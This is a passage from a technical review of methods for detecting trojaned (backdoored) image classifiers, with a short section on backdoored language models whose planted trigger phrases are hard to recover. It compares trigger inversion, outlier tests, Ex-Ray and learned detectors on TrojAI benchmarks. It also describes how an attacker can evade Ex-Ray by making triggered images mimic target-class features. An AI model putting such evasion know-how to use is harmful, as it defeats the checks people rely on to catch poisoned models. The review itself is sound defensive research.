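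One of the four attacks limited its trigger to 4 levels, as the search does, so it suits the search well. But CLIP-Inspector also identified the target label in all ten models with an overlay that changed colours by 40 levels or more, and in eight of ten with a warp. Evidently the search can succeed even when it can't reproduce the planted trigger, as long as a fainter pattern activates the same backdoor. CLIP-Inspector's three mistakes were all on datasets whose classes CLIP separates poorly.

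Wrongly assuming that the trigger is a patch can also cause errors before inversion begins. InverTune, the defence for image-and-text models that can search for both patches and whole-image changes, first has to identify the target label. It applies an adversarial patch to many images and takes the label the model predicts most often.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined this step on a trojaned CLIP model whose target was "banana". When the planted trigger was a patch, InverTune correctly identified "banana". For a trigger that covered the whole image and had the same target, InverTune selected "screen", which the model predicted for 73% of the patched images.

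They then used InverTune to repair the second model. With "screen" as the target, the repair reduced the ASR only from 93.77% to 72.62%. With the correct label, the ASR fell to 3.45%, with identical accuracy on clean images. Wang, Cai and colleagues are promoting a rival defence, and they built this single model for the test. But the two repairs differed only in the label, so the comparison isolates the cause well. The researchers found the same problem with an existing whole-image attack whose target was "mushroom". InverTune identified the target as "maraca", and its repair left an ASR of 55.70%.

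Assuming that the trigger covers the whole image can mislead in the same way. Using two trojaned models with "mushroom" as the target, the researchers altered clean images to change their features as much as possible, without aiming at any label. They then ranked all 1,000 classes by how much their probability rose. In the model with a whole-image trigger, "mushroom" ranked first when the alteration was a faint change to the whole image, but 218th when it was a patch. In the model with a patch trigger, "mushroom" ranked first with a patch and 147th with a faint change to the whole image. An inspector who doesn't know what form the trigger takes would need to try both kinds of alteration.

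## Turning recovered triggers into a verdict on the model

A trigger search returns a pattern for every model, including clean ones, so the inspector has to judge whether the patterns are unusual. Neural Cleanse compares the patterns found for different labels of the same model. Hu and colleagues instead train a small network on hundreds of models known to be clean or trojaned. Either approach can mistake a natural trigger for a planted one, so other researchers have developed tests to tell the two apart.

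### Comparing mask sizes across labels

After searching every label, Wang and colleagues look for one whose mask is much smaller than the rest. They measure the gap with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values barely affect. If $s_k$ is the mask size for label $k$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the MAD is the median of the distances $|s_k-\tilde s|$. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

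$$a_k=\frac{|s_k-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspect if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

The code for Neural Cleanse comes with a trojaned traffic-sign classifier as an example. Its median mask size is 64.47 and its scaled deviation (the denominator) is 13.24. The mask for label 33 has a size of 16.12, so its index is

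$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65.$$

Any mask smaller than about 38 would have an index above 2, and label 33 is the only label with one.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six trojaned models had a label with an index above 3, and no label in the clean versions reached 2. They interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. This overstates the evidence, because the test covers many labels. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, so a clean model with 43 labels would have one such label on average, and a model with 1,283 labels would have 29. In the trojaned face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the true target but also 23 labels that were not targets. Wang and colleagues consider such errors harmless, because those labels really are easier to attack and repairing them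 lowers accuracy by less than 1%. The errors may be harmless to someone who plans to repair the model anyway, but not to someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

### Where the outlier test fails

The test needs enough clean labels to establish what a normal mask size is. The table gives three made-up examples.

| Model | Mask sizes | Scaled deviation | Index of smallest mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
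| Trojaned, 5 classes | 15, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 29.7 | 1.5 | Missed |
| Clean, 5 classes | 50, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 3.0 | 3.4 | False alarm |
| Trojaned, 10 classes, 3 targets | 15, 15, 15, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 22.2 | 1.9 | Missed |

With five classes, the MAD depends only on the two sizes closest to the median. If those sizes are far from the median, a mask a quarter of the median size passes as normal, but if they are close, a mask only 17% smaller than the median is flagged. With two classes, the test can never flag a mask, because both masks are equally far from the median and the index is always 0.67.

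In the third example, the masks for the three target labels increase the spread that the test measures them against. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in practice, where the test could detect at most 3 target labels out of 10 for handwritten digits, 8 out of 43 for traffic signs and 375 out of 1,283 for faces. The search still worked on traffic-sign models with more than eight target labels. Every target label had a smaller mask than any non-target label, and the recovered triggers looked like the planted ones, so a person inspecting them could have spotted the attack.

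The test also misses large triggers. In traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14, because the mask recovered for the target label was then about as large as those for the clean labels.

False alarms occur when one clean class is easy to imitate. A small mask may mean that an attacker planted a trigger, or that a few pixels are enough to make any sign look like a "no entry" sign. The test uses only the mask's size, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

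### A network trained to recognise trojaned models

Hu and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a trojan-detection network, which learns from examples how the triggers recovered from trojaned models differ from those recovered from clean ones. It receives these measurements of each patch candidate:

- the label-flipping loss and the diversity loss;
- the share of the image's pixels that the mask covers;
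- the mask's average position and its spread, both horizontally and vertically;
- the topological loss, the number of connected components, and the mean and standard deviation of their sizes.

These eleven numbers help separate planted triggers from the two kinds of false trigger that Hu and colleagues describe. Adversarial noise tends to be scattered in many pieces, while a change to the object itself tends to cover the middle of the sign. The list leaves out the label each candidate leads to, so the network can't detect whether candidates from different images all lead to "speed limit", which would be a strong sign of an all-to-one trojan.

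If $v_i$ is the list of measurements for candidate $i$, and the model has $n$ candidates in total, the score $s$ is

$$h_i=\text{MLP}_\alpha(v_i),\qquad h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad s=\text{MLP}_\beta(h).$$

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that turns one list of numbers into another. The first MLP processes each candidate trigger separately, and the second turns the average of the results into a score for the whole model. Colour filters have a separate first MLP, and their results are averaged separately. The method joins this average to the patch average before the second MLP computes the score.

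Averaging lets the same detector work on models with different numbers of classes. With two candidates per class, a 5-class model has 10 candidates and a 25-class model has 50, but the average has the same length in both cases. The order of the candidates doesn't affect the average, which is appropriate because class numbers are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues also suggest combining the candidates with recurrent networks or Transformers, but found that simple averaging detected trojans best.

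The disadvantage of averaging is that it dilutes the signal from a single suspicious candidate. Suppose the first network outputs 1 for a highly suspicious candidate and 0 for the others. One suspicious candidate gives an average of 0.1 in the 5-class model but only 0.02 in the 25-class model. Taking the maximum would avoid this, but a single false trigger could then cause an alarm.

The network also needs many example models. For each TrojAI round, Hu and colleagues trained it on 80% of about 1,000 models, half of them trojaned. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on round 4, compared with 0.63 when they applied the MAD test to their triggers instead. Few inspectors have 800 labelled models for the same kind of task, or the data to train them, and a detector trained on polygons and road signs may not recognise other attacks. Hu and colleagues argue that learning from labelled models is unavoidable,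 because attackers can use the whole training set while a defender has only the model and a few images.

### Natural triggers

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, found a natural trigger, one that nobody had planted, in a clean ImageNet model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels made the model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak, and any model that separates the two species may have a similar weakness.

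Natural triggers are also common among traffic signs. In one clean model from round 2 of TrojAI, two classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. The search recovers a patch resembling the target class's symbol, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS, which scans for suspicious neurons, wrongly report a trojan. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round have natural triggers that are hard to tell from planted ones.

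A limit on trigger size doesn't solve the problem. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow large triggers to find them all. When Liu and colleagues set the limit to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. ABS also had its highest false alarm rate in round 4, where NIST supplied only two to five clean images per class, because it is easy to find a meaningless pattern that flips so few images.

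### Ex-Ray's test of the trigger's features

Ex-Ray, a method by Liu and colleagues, checks whether a recovered trigger merely reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. The two octagons differ in their central symbol. A trigger is natural if it changes the same internal features as swapping the symbols does, and probably planted if it changes other features.

Like FeatureRE, Ex-Ray splits the classifier at a late layer into a feature part $A$ and a prediction part $B$. Given images $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and $x_T$ of the target class $T$, it searches for the smallest feature mask $M$ that satisfies two conditions:

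$$B\big((1-M)\odot A(x_V)+M\odot A(x_T)\big)=T,$$

$$B\big((1-M)\odot A(x_T)+M\odot A(x_V)\big)=V.$$

Exchanging the selected features must turn each class into the other. Both directions are necessary because a trigger can add features of the target class or suppress features of the source class, and the first condition alone may miss the suppressed features.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes. It computes another, $M_2$, from source-class images with and without the recovered trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

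$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2)>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\Big).$$

Suppose $M_1$ selects ten features and $M_2$ selects eight. With a threshold $\beta$ of 0.5, the trigger is natural if the masks share more than four features. The masks can differ by chance, especially with few images, so Ex-Ray has a second test. It uses each mask to exchange features between the other pair of image sets. If this still changes more than 80% of the predictions as intended, the trigger also counts as natural. If all the recovered triggers are natural, Ex-Ray classifies the model as clean.

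Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS, which they had set to allow large triggers so that it would miss few trojans. The table gives the numbers of trojaned models detected and clean models wrongly flagged.

| Models | Detected by ABS | False alarms by ABS | Detected with Ex-Ray | False alarms with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
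| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 | 0 |

Ex-Ray removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every row, but on the TrojAI models it also discarded between 15% and 30% of the correct detections. Liu and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. The largest gain, on the round 4 polygon models, is less impressive because ABS started so low. ABS was right 44% of the time on its own and 86% of the time with Ex-Ray, while calling every model clean would have been right 78% of the time.

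Stronger evidence comes from the models that NIST kept hidden from the competing teams. On those, adding Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

Ex-Ray helped much less when the scanner already included a trained classifier. When Liu and colleagues added it to one such scanner, from SRI International, false alarms fell from 17 to 9 out of 158 clean models, and accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 88.2%. A classifier trained on labelled models apparently learns to reject most natural triggers without Ex-Ray.

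Two of Ex-Ray's mistakes show the limits of comparing features. In one clean model, the source and target classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance changed the prediction. The recovered pattern looked like noise and shared few features with the real difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray classified it as a planted trigger. In a trojaned model, the two classes differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

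An attacker can cause the second kind of mistake by training the model to give triggered images the same internal features as the target class. Liu and colleagues tested one such model against 20 clean ones. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, they could detect the trojan only by wrongly flagging 65% of the clean models. The attack also reduced the trojaned model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

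### Natural trojans in the TrojAI image models

Reese and colleagues, the programme's evaluators, investigated natural triggers by starting with the clean models that the most teams misjudged. Using each team's best detector, they counted the clean test models that at least half of the teams misjudged, and found 7 out of 50 in round 1, 2 out of 72 in round 2, 11 out of 144 in round 3 and 6 out of 144 in round 4. The low number for round 2 doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' figure of up to 40%, because they estimated how often natural triggers occur, while the evaluators measured how often the best detectors failed to filter them out.

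With the same limit on trigger size, ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3, where NIST had begun training models to resist adversarial examples, than in round 2. In round 4, however, the misjudged clean models tended to be those with the strongest such training. Many similarly trained models were judged correctly, and Reese and colleagues don't claim that the training caused the errors.

The evaluators also tried to create triggers for the clean and trojaned traffic-sign models of round 11, a later image-classification round. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed them on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack with five random seeds. Large patches worked well on both kinds of model, since a big enough patch effectively becomes the main sign. Only the small patches on the sign were informative. They covered 5% to 15% of its area, as the planted polygons did.

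Only trojaned models had many small patches with very high success rates, and most of these patches were the planted trigger. Among the patches that worked on more than 80% of images from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% produced the attacker's target label, and most looked like the original polygon. After the evaluators excluded patches that matched a planted trigger's labels, no small patch on the sign had a success rate above 80%, compared with close to 100% for planted triggers.

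Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers were not distorting the programme's scores. The result gives inspectors a benchmark, though it may not apply elsewhere. The round 11 models had defences against adversarial examples, and the hummingbird patch reached 78% in an ordinary ImageNet model, very close to the limit.

### Does the pattern transfer between images?

Huster and Ekwedike base their detector, TOP, on the observation that adversarial perturbations transfer between images more readily in trojaned models than in clean ones. For each of $n$ clean images, they find a perturbation that changes the model's prediction, without specifying a target label. They then add each perturbation to every image. The fool rate is the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the prediction changes. The fool concentration is the largest share that moves to any single label:

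$$FC=\max_k\ \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\hat y(x_i+\delta_j)=k\ \text{and}\ \hat y(x_i)\neq k\}.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the perturbation found on image $j$, $\hat y$ is the predicted label, and the bold 1 counts the combinations that meet the condition. With 20 images there are 400 combinations. If 300 of them change the prediction, 240 of those to "speed limit", the fool rate is 0.75 and the fool concentration is 0.60.

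The fool concentration records whether different images end up with the same label, which Hu and colleagues' measurements don't capture. In a test on small pictures of clothing, it was 0.02 for a clean convolutional network and between 0.15 and 0.77 for four trojaned ones. It also separated clean from trojaned TrojAI models better than the fool rate did.

The method needs few labelled models. Huster and Ekwedike computed the fool concentration at many perturbation strengths and used a simple classifier to combine the results. When calibrated on just one clean and one trojaned model, the detector had an AUC above 0.8 in each of the first three TrojAI rounds. When they trained it on one round and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 when both sets of models came from the same round. So the detector kept some of its accuracy on unfamiliar models,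 although all three rounds used synthetic traffic signs.

One-to-one triggers weaken the signal. If the images come equally from 25 classes, even a perfect one-to-one trigger moves only 4% of them to the target label. An inspector can instead measure transfer within each class, but this requires several images per class.

Transferability can also help in the two-class case, where the outlier test never flags a model. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) propose a statistic called expected transferability for models with only two classes or with several trojans. They report that a single threshold works across datasets, attacks and search methods, without needing clean models for reference.

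Transfer alone does not prove that a model is trojaned, because universal adversarial perturbations also work on most images in clean models.

### Checking a flagged model

When one of these tests flags a model, the easiest next step is to try the recovered trigger on images that the search did not use. If natural triggers work on at most 80% of images, as in the round 11 tests, the chance that one flips all of 14 new images is at most 4.4%. For a one-to-one trigger, all 14 images have to come from the source class, and NIST supplied fewer than 14 per class in round 4.

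The inspector can then repeat the search with new random seeds. If each run ends at a different label, the patterns are probably adversarial noise or the products of failed searches. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a trojan, because the search can also end at the same clean class every time if that class is easy to imitate.

To help rule out this explanation, the inspector can run the same search, with the same settings and number of images, on clean models of similar design that do the same task. If those models also have a small trigger for "no entry", the class is probably just easy to imitate. A few clean models can be enough to expose this kind of false alarm. With 19 comparable clean models, a twentieth clean model would have the most extreme result only 5% of the time.

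The last check is to compare the trigger with images of the target class. A patch that resembles the target's features, such as the junco's beak, is probably natural. An unrelated shape is more suspicious, though it may not be the attacker's trigger, since trojaned models also respond to many other patterns.

A trigger that looks like a real object can still be planted. Liu and colleagues examined a model in which the attacker's trigger was a combination of a car and an aeroplane, and the target label was "bird". The recovered pattern contained what looked like wheels, which birds do not have, and Ex-Ray correctly classified it as planted.

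## Testing whether the priors improve detection

Hu and colleagues tested their complete method on about 4,500 image classifiers, half of them trojaned. It detected trojans far more accurately than the five earlier methods they compared it with. Both priors seem to have helped, but most of the advantage probably comes from the trained trojan-detection network.

### The test models

The researchers trained 400 of the models themselves, 200 to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 200 to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For the trojaned models, they used square triggers and poisoned 20% of the training images, a high rate that usually makes a trojan easier to find.

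The other models came from the first four rounds of the TrojAI programme. They classify invented traffic signs on road backgrounds, and NIST made the task harder each round.

| Round | Models | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Five classes, three architectures, and polygon triggers that work on every class |
| 2 | 1,104 | 5 to 25 classes, 23 architectures, colour filters as well as polygons, and one, two or all classes as sources |
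| 3 | 1,008 | As in round 2, but with training to resist adversarial examples |
| 4 | 1,008 | One-to-one triggers, sometimes several per model, some of which work only under a condition such as a certain position or colour |

For each set of models, Hu and colleagues trained the detection network on 80% of the models, used 10% for validation and tested it on the remaining 10%. They repeated this eight times with different splits. Each test in a TrojAI round therefore covered about 100 models. The training and test models always came from the same round, so the scores don't measure how well the network would recognise a kind of trigger absent from its training models.

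### Comparison with five other detectors

The five baselines are Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS, ULP and DLTND. ABS looks for suspicious neurons. ULP passes a few learned patterns through a model and classifies the model from its outputs. DLTND compares perturbations that fool the model on single images with perturbations that fool it on many. The table gives the average AUC of each method.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
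|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| TABOR | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ULP | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DLTND | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In round 4, the new method's AUC was 0.92, while the baselines scored between 0.52 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for a trigger that works on all classes, and every trigger in round 4 works on only one.

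Two baselines also scored lower than in other studies. Neural Cleanse should have done better in round 1, where every trigger works on all classes, but it scored 0.50, compared with the 0.73 that Shen and colleagues measured on models from the same round. ABS scored lower in rounds 2 and 3 than in Liu and colleagues' tests on NIST's hidden models. Hu and colleagues ran some baselines with the original developers' code and took other scores from related papers. Different settings or test models could explain the lower scores, so the table may overstate the improvement.

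The new method also had information that most of the baselines lacked. It learned from about 800 labelled models per TrojAI round, while Neural Cleanse, for example, evaluates each model on its own. Hu and colleagues say in their appendix that the labelled models partly explain their strong results. But labelled models don't guarantee a good detector, since ULP also learns from them and its AUC never rose above 0.59.

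K-Arm, the scanner that concentrates on the most promising labels, did about as well as the new method. Hu and colleagues quote accuracies of 0.90, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89 for K-Arm in the four rounds, and 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 for their own method. The K-Arm figures are identical to the AUCs that Shen and colleagues report, so this comparison may mix accuracy with AUC. Comparing AUCs for both methods gives much the same result.

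K-Arm was tested on an easier task, because Shen and colleagues left out models with filter triggers. But it reached these scores without a topological loss, a diversity loss or a trained detection network. An AUC of about 0.9 on these models therefore doesn't require the two priors.

### Removing one prior at a time

Hu and colleagues measured what each prior contributes by removing the priors one at a time and testing the method on round 4. They also varied the number of labelled models used to train the detection network. Without the diversity loss, each search produced one candidate trigger instead of three.

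| Labelled models | Full method | No topological loss | One candidate, no diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

In all six rows, removing the topological loss lowers the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06, and using a single candidate lowers it by 0.07 to 0.09. Increasing the number of labelled models from 25 to 800 has a larger effect, raising the AUC by 0.15 to 0.17 in every column.

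The priors may matter most to an inspector with few labelled models. With half as many labelled models, the full method still does slightly better than the version without the topological loss, and with a quarter as many, it does slightly better than the single-candidate version. For example, the full method has an AUC of 0.86 with 200 labelled models, while the single-candidate version has 0.85 with 800.

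The effect of the topological loss is small compared with the variation between test splits. With 800 labelled models, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.06 for the full method and 0.04 without the topological loss. Dividing each by the square root of eight, the number of splits, gives rough uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.014 for the two averages. The uncertainty in their difference is then about 0.025, nearly as large as the difference of 0.03. For the single-candidate version, the difference of 0.07 is about three times its uncertainty.

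The order is consistent across the six rows, which makes it more likely that the topological loss has a real effect. But the rows are not independent, because they all use models from round 4 and probably share many of the same recovered triggers. Comparing the versions split by split would be a more sensitive test, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

### Which combinations are missing

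The tests also leave out combinations that would separate the effects of the two priors. The table lists the versions tested on round 4 with 800 labelled models, along with two informative versions that the paper does not report.

| Topological loss | Candidates per search | Diversity loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | Yes | 0.92 |
| Yes | 2 | Yes | 0.89 |
| Yes | 1 | No | 0.85 |
| No | 3 | Yes | 0.89 |
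| Yes | 3 | No | Not reported |
| No | 1 | No | Not reported |

The AUC rises from 0.85 with one candidate to 0.89 with two and 0.92 with three. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity loss. But three ordinary searches from random starting points would also give more chances to find the true trigger. Averaging the measurements of three candidates could also give the detection network a steadier signal, even if none of them were the true trigger.

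Three random restarts without the diversity loss would show whether the benefit comes from running more searches, in which case they would also reach 0.92, or from the variety, in which case they would stay near 0.85.

Testing a version with neither prior would show how well the detection network does with triggers from an ordinary search, and whether the priors' benefits overlap. Removing the priors separately lowers the AUC by 0.03 and 0.07, so an AUC of 0.82 without both would mean that their effects add up. A much lower AUC would mean that each prior partly makes up for the absence of the other.

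The detection network normally receives the topological loss and the number of connected components among its measurements. The paper doesn't say whether the network still received them in the test that removed the topological loss from the search. If it didn't, some of the 0.03 difference may come from giving the network less information about each trigger, rather than from the change in the search.

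Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the topological loss and reported that the AUC changed little, though it was highest at a weight of 10. An inspector therefore doesn't need to tune this weight precisely, at least on models like those in round 4.

### Detection without labelled models

Hu and colleagues compared the recovered triggers more fairly on round 4 by applying the same simple decision rule, Neural Cleanse's outlier test, to every method. Their own method's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.63, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 and the other four methods scored between 0.52 and 0.56. They describe all these results as unsatisfactory.

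The lead over Neural Cleanse therefore shrinks from 0.34 to 0.05. This suggests that most of the original lead came from the trained network, but it doesn't prove that the new triggers are only slightly better. The outlier test checks whether one label stands out, so it is poorly suited to a search without a target label or to a one-to-one trigger, and the new triggers may contain useful information that it doesn't use. Training the same detection network on triggers from Neural Cleanse would show how much the choice of search matters, but the paper doesn't report this test.

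With enough labelled models, a detector may not need triggers. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) pick the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from trojaned models, and train a linear classifier on them. In TrojAI rounds where all the models started from a common pre-trained model, they first subtract that model's weights, so that the classifier uses only the changes made by later training.

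On round 11, a later image-classification round, this classifier had an AUC of 0.99 without running any of the models on an image. The best competing method on the public leaderboard scored 0.96. The classifier generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture.

The classifier failed in round 13, which tested object detectors. The test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The classifier's AUC was 0.52, while the best method, a form of trigger inversion, scored 0.93. No other technique on the leaderboard scored above 0.8. The case for trigger inversion is therefore strongest when the models to be inspected differ from the labelled examples, but Hu and colleagues did not test their method under those conditions.

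### Do the recovered triggers match the planted ones?

Hu and colleagues claim that the priors improve both detection and the quality of the recovered triggers. They support the claim about quality with pictures, in which their triggers look more compact than those of Neural Cleanse, ABS, TABOR and K-Arm. They do not measure how much of the planted trigger the search recovers. Better detection is only indirect evidence of better recovery, because a trigger can be useful for detection without resembling the planted one.

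Sun and Kolter's single-image test gives some independent evidence. On the model with a polygon trigger, patterns from Hu and colleagues' search worked on more new images than those from Neural Cleanse, but on far fewer than the planted trigger did.

A common measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). If $M$ is the set of pixels in the recovered mask and $P$ is the set in the planted one, then

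$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap P|}{|M\cup P|}.$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two masks is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the planted trigger is a 5-by-5 square, and the search returns a square of the same size shifted two pixels right and one pixel down. The squares share 12 pixels and together cover 38, so the IoU is 0.32. A mask entirely inside the trigger that covers only a third of it has about the same IoU.

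In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report on a 2022 competition that used this measure. For the trigger-recovery task, the organisers trained 2,000 trojaned models on four image datasets. Each trigger was a rectangle of randomly coloured pixels, with its own size and position. In separate tasks, teams had to name the target label and tell trojaned models from clean ones.

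| Task and measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojaned models (AUC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Naming the target label (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Recovering the trigger's mask (IoU) | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The team that was best at recovering triggers was also the best at naming the target label, which it almost always got right. Even so, its masks had an average overlap of only 28.4% with the planted ones. A team that combined K-Arm with Tao and colleagues' maskless search scored 28.1%. The winner of the detection task, which used summary statistics of each layer's weights, was near-perfect at detection but scored only 11.1% for overlap.

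Mazeika and colleagues caution that perfect overlap may be too much to expect, because training can accidentally create additional triggers. But they trained these models to behave normally when shown an incorrect trigger, which should have reduced the number of such triggers, so the low scores probably also reflect weaknesses in the searches. These models would suit a test of the topological prior because every planted mask is in one piece.

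Other shape priors do seem to improve the overlap. On traffic signs, the averages that Guo and colleagues report convert to an IoU of about 0.50 for TABOR and 0.33 for Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.31 and 0.04. TABOR does not penalise the number of pieces, so its results support using priors in general but are little evidence for the topological one.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish between detecting a trojan and restoring its trigger. If a pattern covers the planted trigger but extends beyond it, they count it as a correct detection and a poor restoration.

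*Isolate Trigger* notes that researchers have traditionally paid less attention to the precision of recovered triggers than to detection and repair. It measures precision by average pixel difference, which compares the colours of the recovered and planted triggers, and by functional integrity, which is the share of images that the recovered trigger causes the model to misclassify. The paper compares its method with three others, including Neural Cleanse and GangSweep, which trains a generator network to produce triggers.

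The face-recognition results show how far the two measures can diverge. The planted trigger was a coloured square that overlapped the face.

| Method | Images misclassified | Average pixel difference |
|---|---|---|
| GangSweep | 97% | 0.56 |
| Neural Cleanse | 99% | 0.15 |
| Isolate Trigger | 99% | 0.07 |

All three methods recovered patterns that made the model misclassify images almost every time, but GangSweep's pattern differed from the planted trigger about eight times as much as Isolate Trigger's did. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger.

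Both measures have weaknesses. Functional integrity counts any misclassification, so a pattern that hides the face could score well. The average pixel difference can be low even for a wrong guess when the trigger is small, because most of the image is blank in both patterns. If the planted trigger is a white 4-by-4 square in a 28-by-28-pixel digit image, a blank guess differs from it by only 0.02 on average. IoU avoids this problem, since a blank guess scores zero.

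Recovering the planted trigger is also difficult outside image classification. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, participants were given language models and the harmful text that a hidden phrase would produce, and had to find the phrase. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the harmful text. The phrases it found scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted ones, while random sentences scored 0.14.

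In a European Space Agency competition, teams tried to reconstruct triggers in models that forecast time series. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), only a few of the top teams accurately recovered a trigger made of rapid random oscillations.

### Results across the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI final report gives scores for teams that used trigger inversion. It says that the method of Hu and colleagues, which it calls TopoTrigger, significantly outperformed other published work at the time. The competing teams wrote the technical chapters about their own methods, so this is not an independent endorsement.

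The table shows the scores Reese and colleagues list for the image-classification rounds. Cross-entropy measures how accurate a detector's probabilities are, and lower is better. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being trojaned would score 0.69.

| Round | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 2 | SRI | 0.88 | 0.47 |
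| 2 | Indiana | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| 3 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 3 | SRI | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Indiana | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 4 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 4 | Purdue | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Indiana | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| 11 | SRI | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The Purdue team, which developed K-Arm and Ex-Ray, had an AUC of at least 0.90 in each of the first four rounds. The Indiana team's round 2 entry ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, which means it was often very confident and wrong. Assigning every model a 50% probability of being trojaned would have given a lower cross-entropy.

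The TopoTrigger paper has several authors who worked at SRI International, and SRI's score of 0.93 in round 4 is close to the paper's 0.92. But the table gives scores by team rather than by method, and the SRI team developed several kinds of detector, so the score is not evidence for TopoTrigger alone. The programme's evaluators also discuss two series of round 4 entries, labelled SRI and SRI-SBU. The SRI entries improved steadily, while the SRI-SBU entries never came close to the programme's target. SBU presumably stands for Stony Brook University, where Hu worked, but the evaluators don't say which method either series used.

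The evaluators also ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. Detectors often did much worse on unfamiliar rounds. SRI's round 4 entries did well on round 4 models but not on models from rounds 2 and 3. Some of Purdue's round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Several entries had trouble even going from round 2 to round 3, although the two rounds differ mainly in the training against adversarial examples.

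The most important missing test for the method of Hu and colleagues is on unfamiliar models, because the method trains a separate detection network for each round. The search could be used on such a model without retraining, since the topological and diversity losses don't depend on labelled models, but the detection network might still misclassify the results.

Many detectors also did better on their training models than on hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorised the training set. The evaluators checked whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set through repeated submissions. They found no sign of this, since the detectors they examined did not do significantly better on the test set than on a reserved set of models.

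### Limits of trigger inversion

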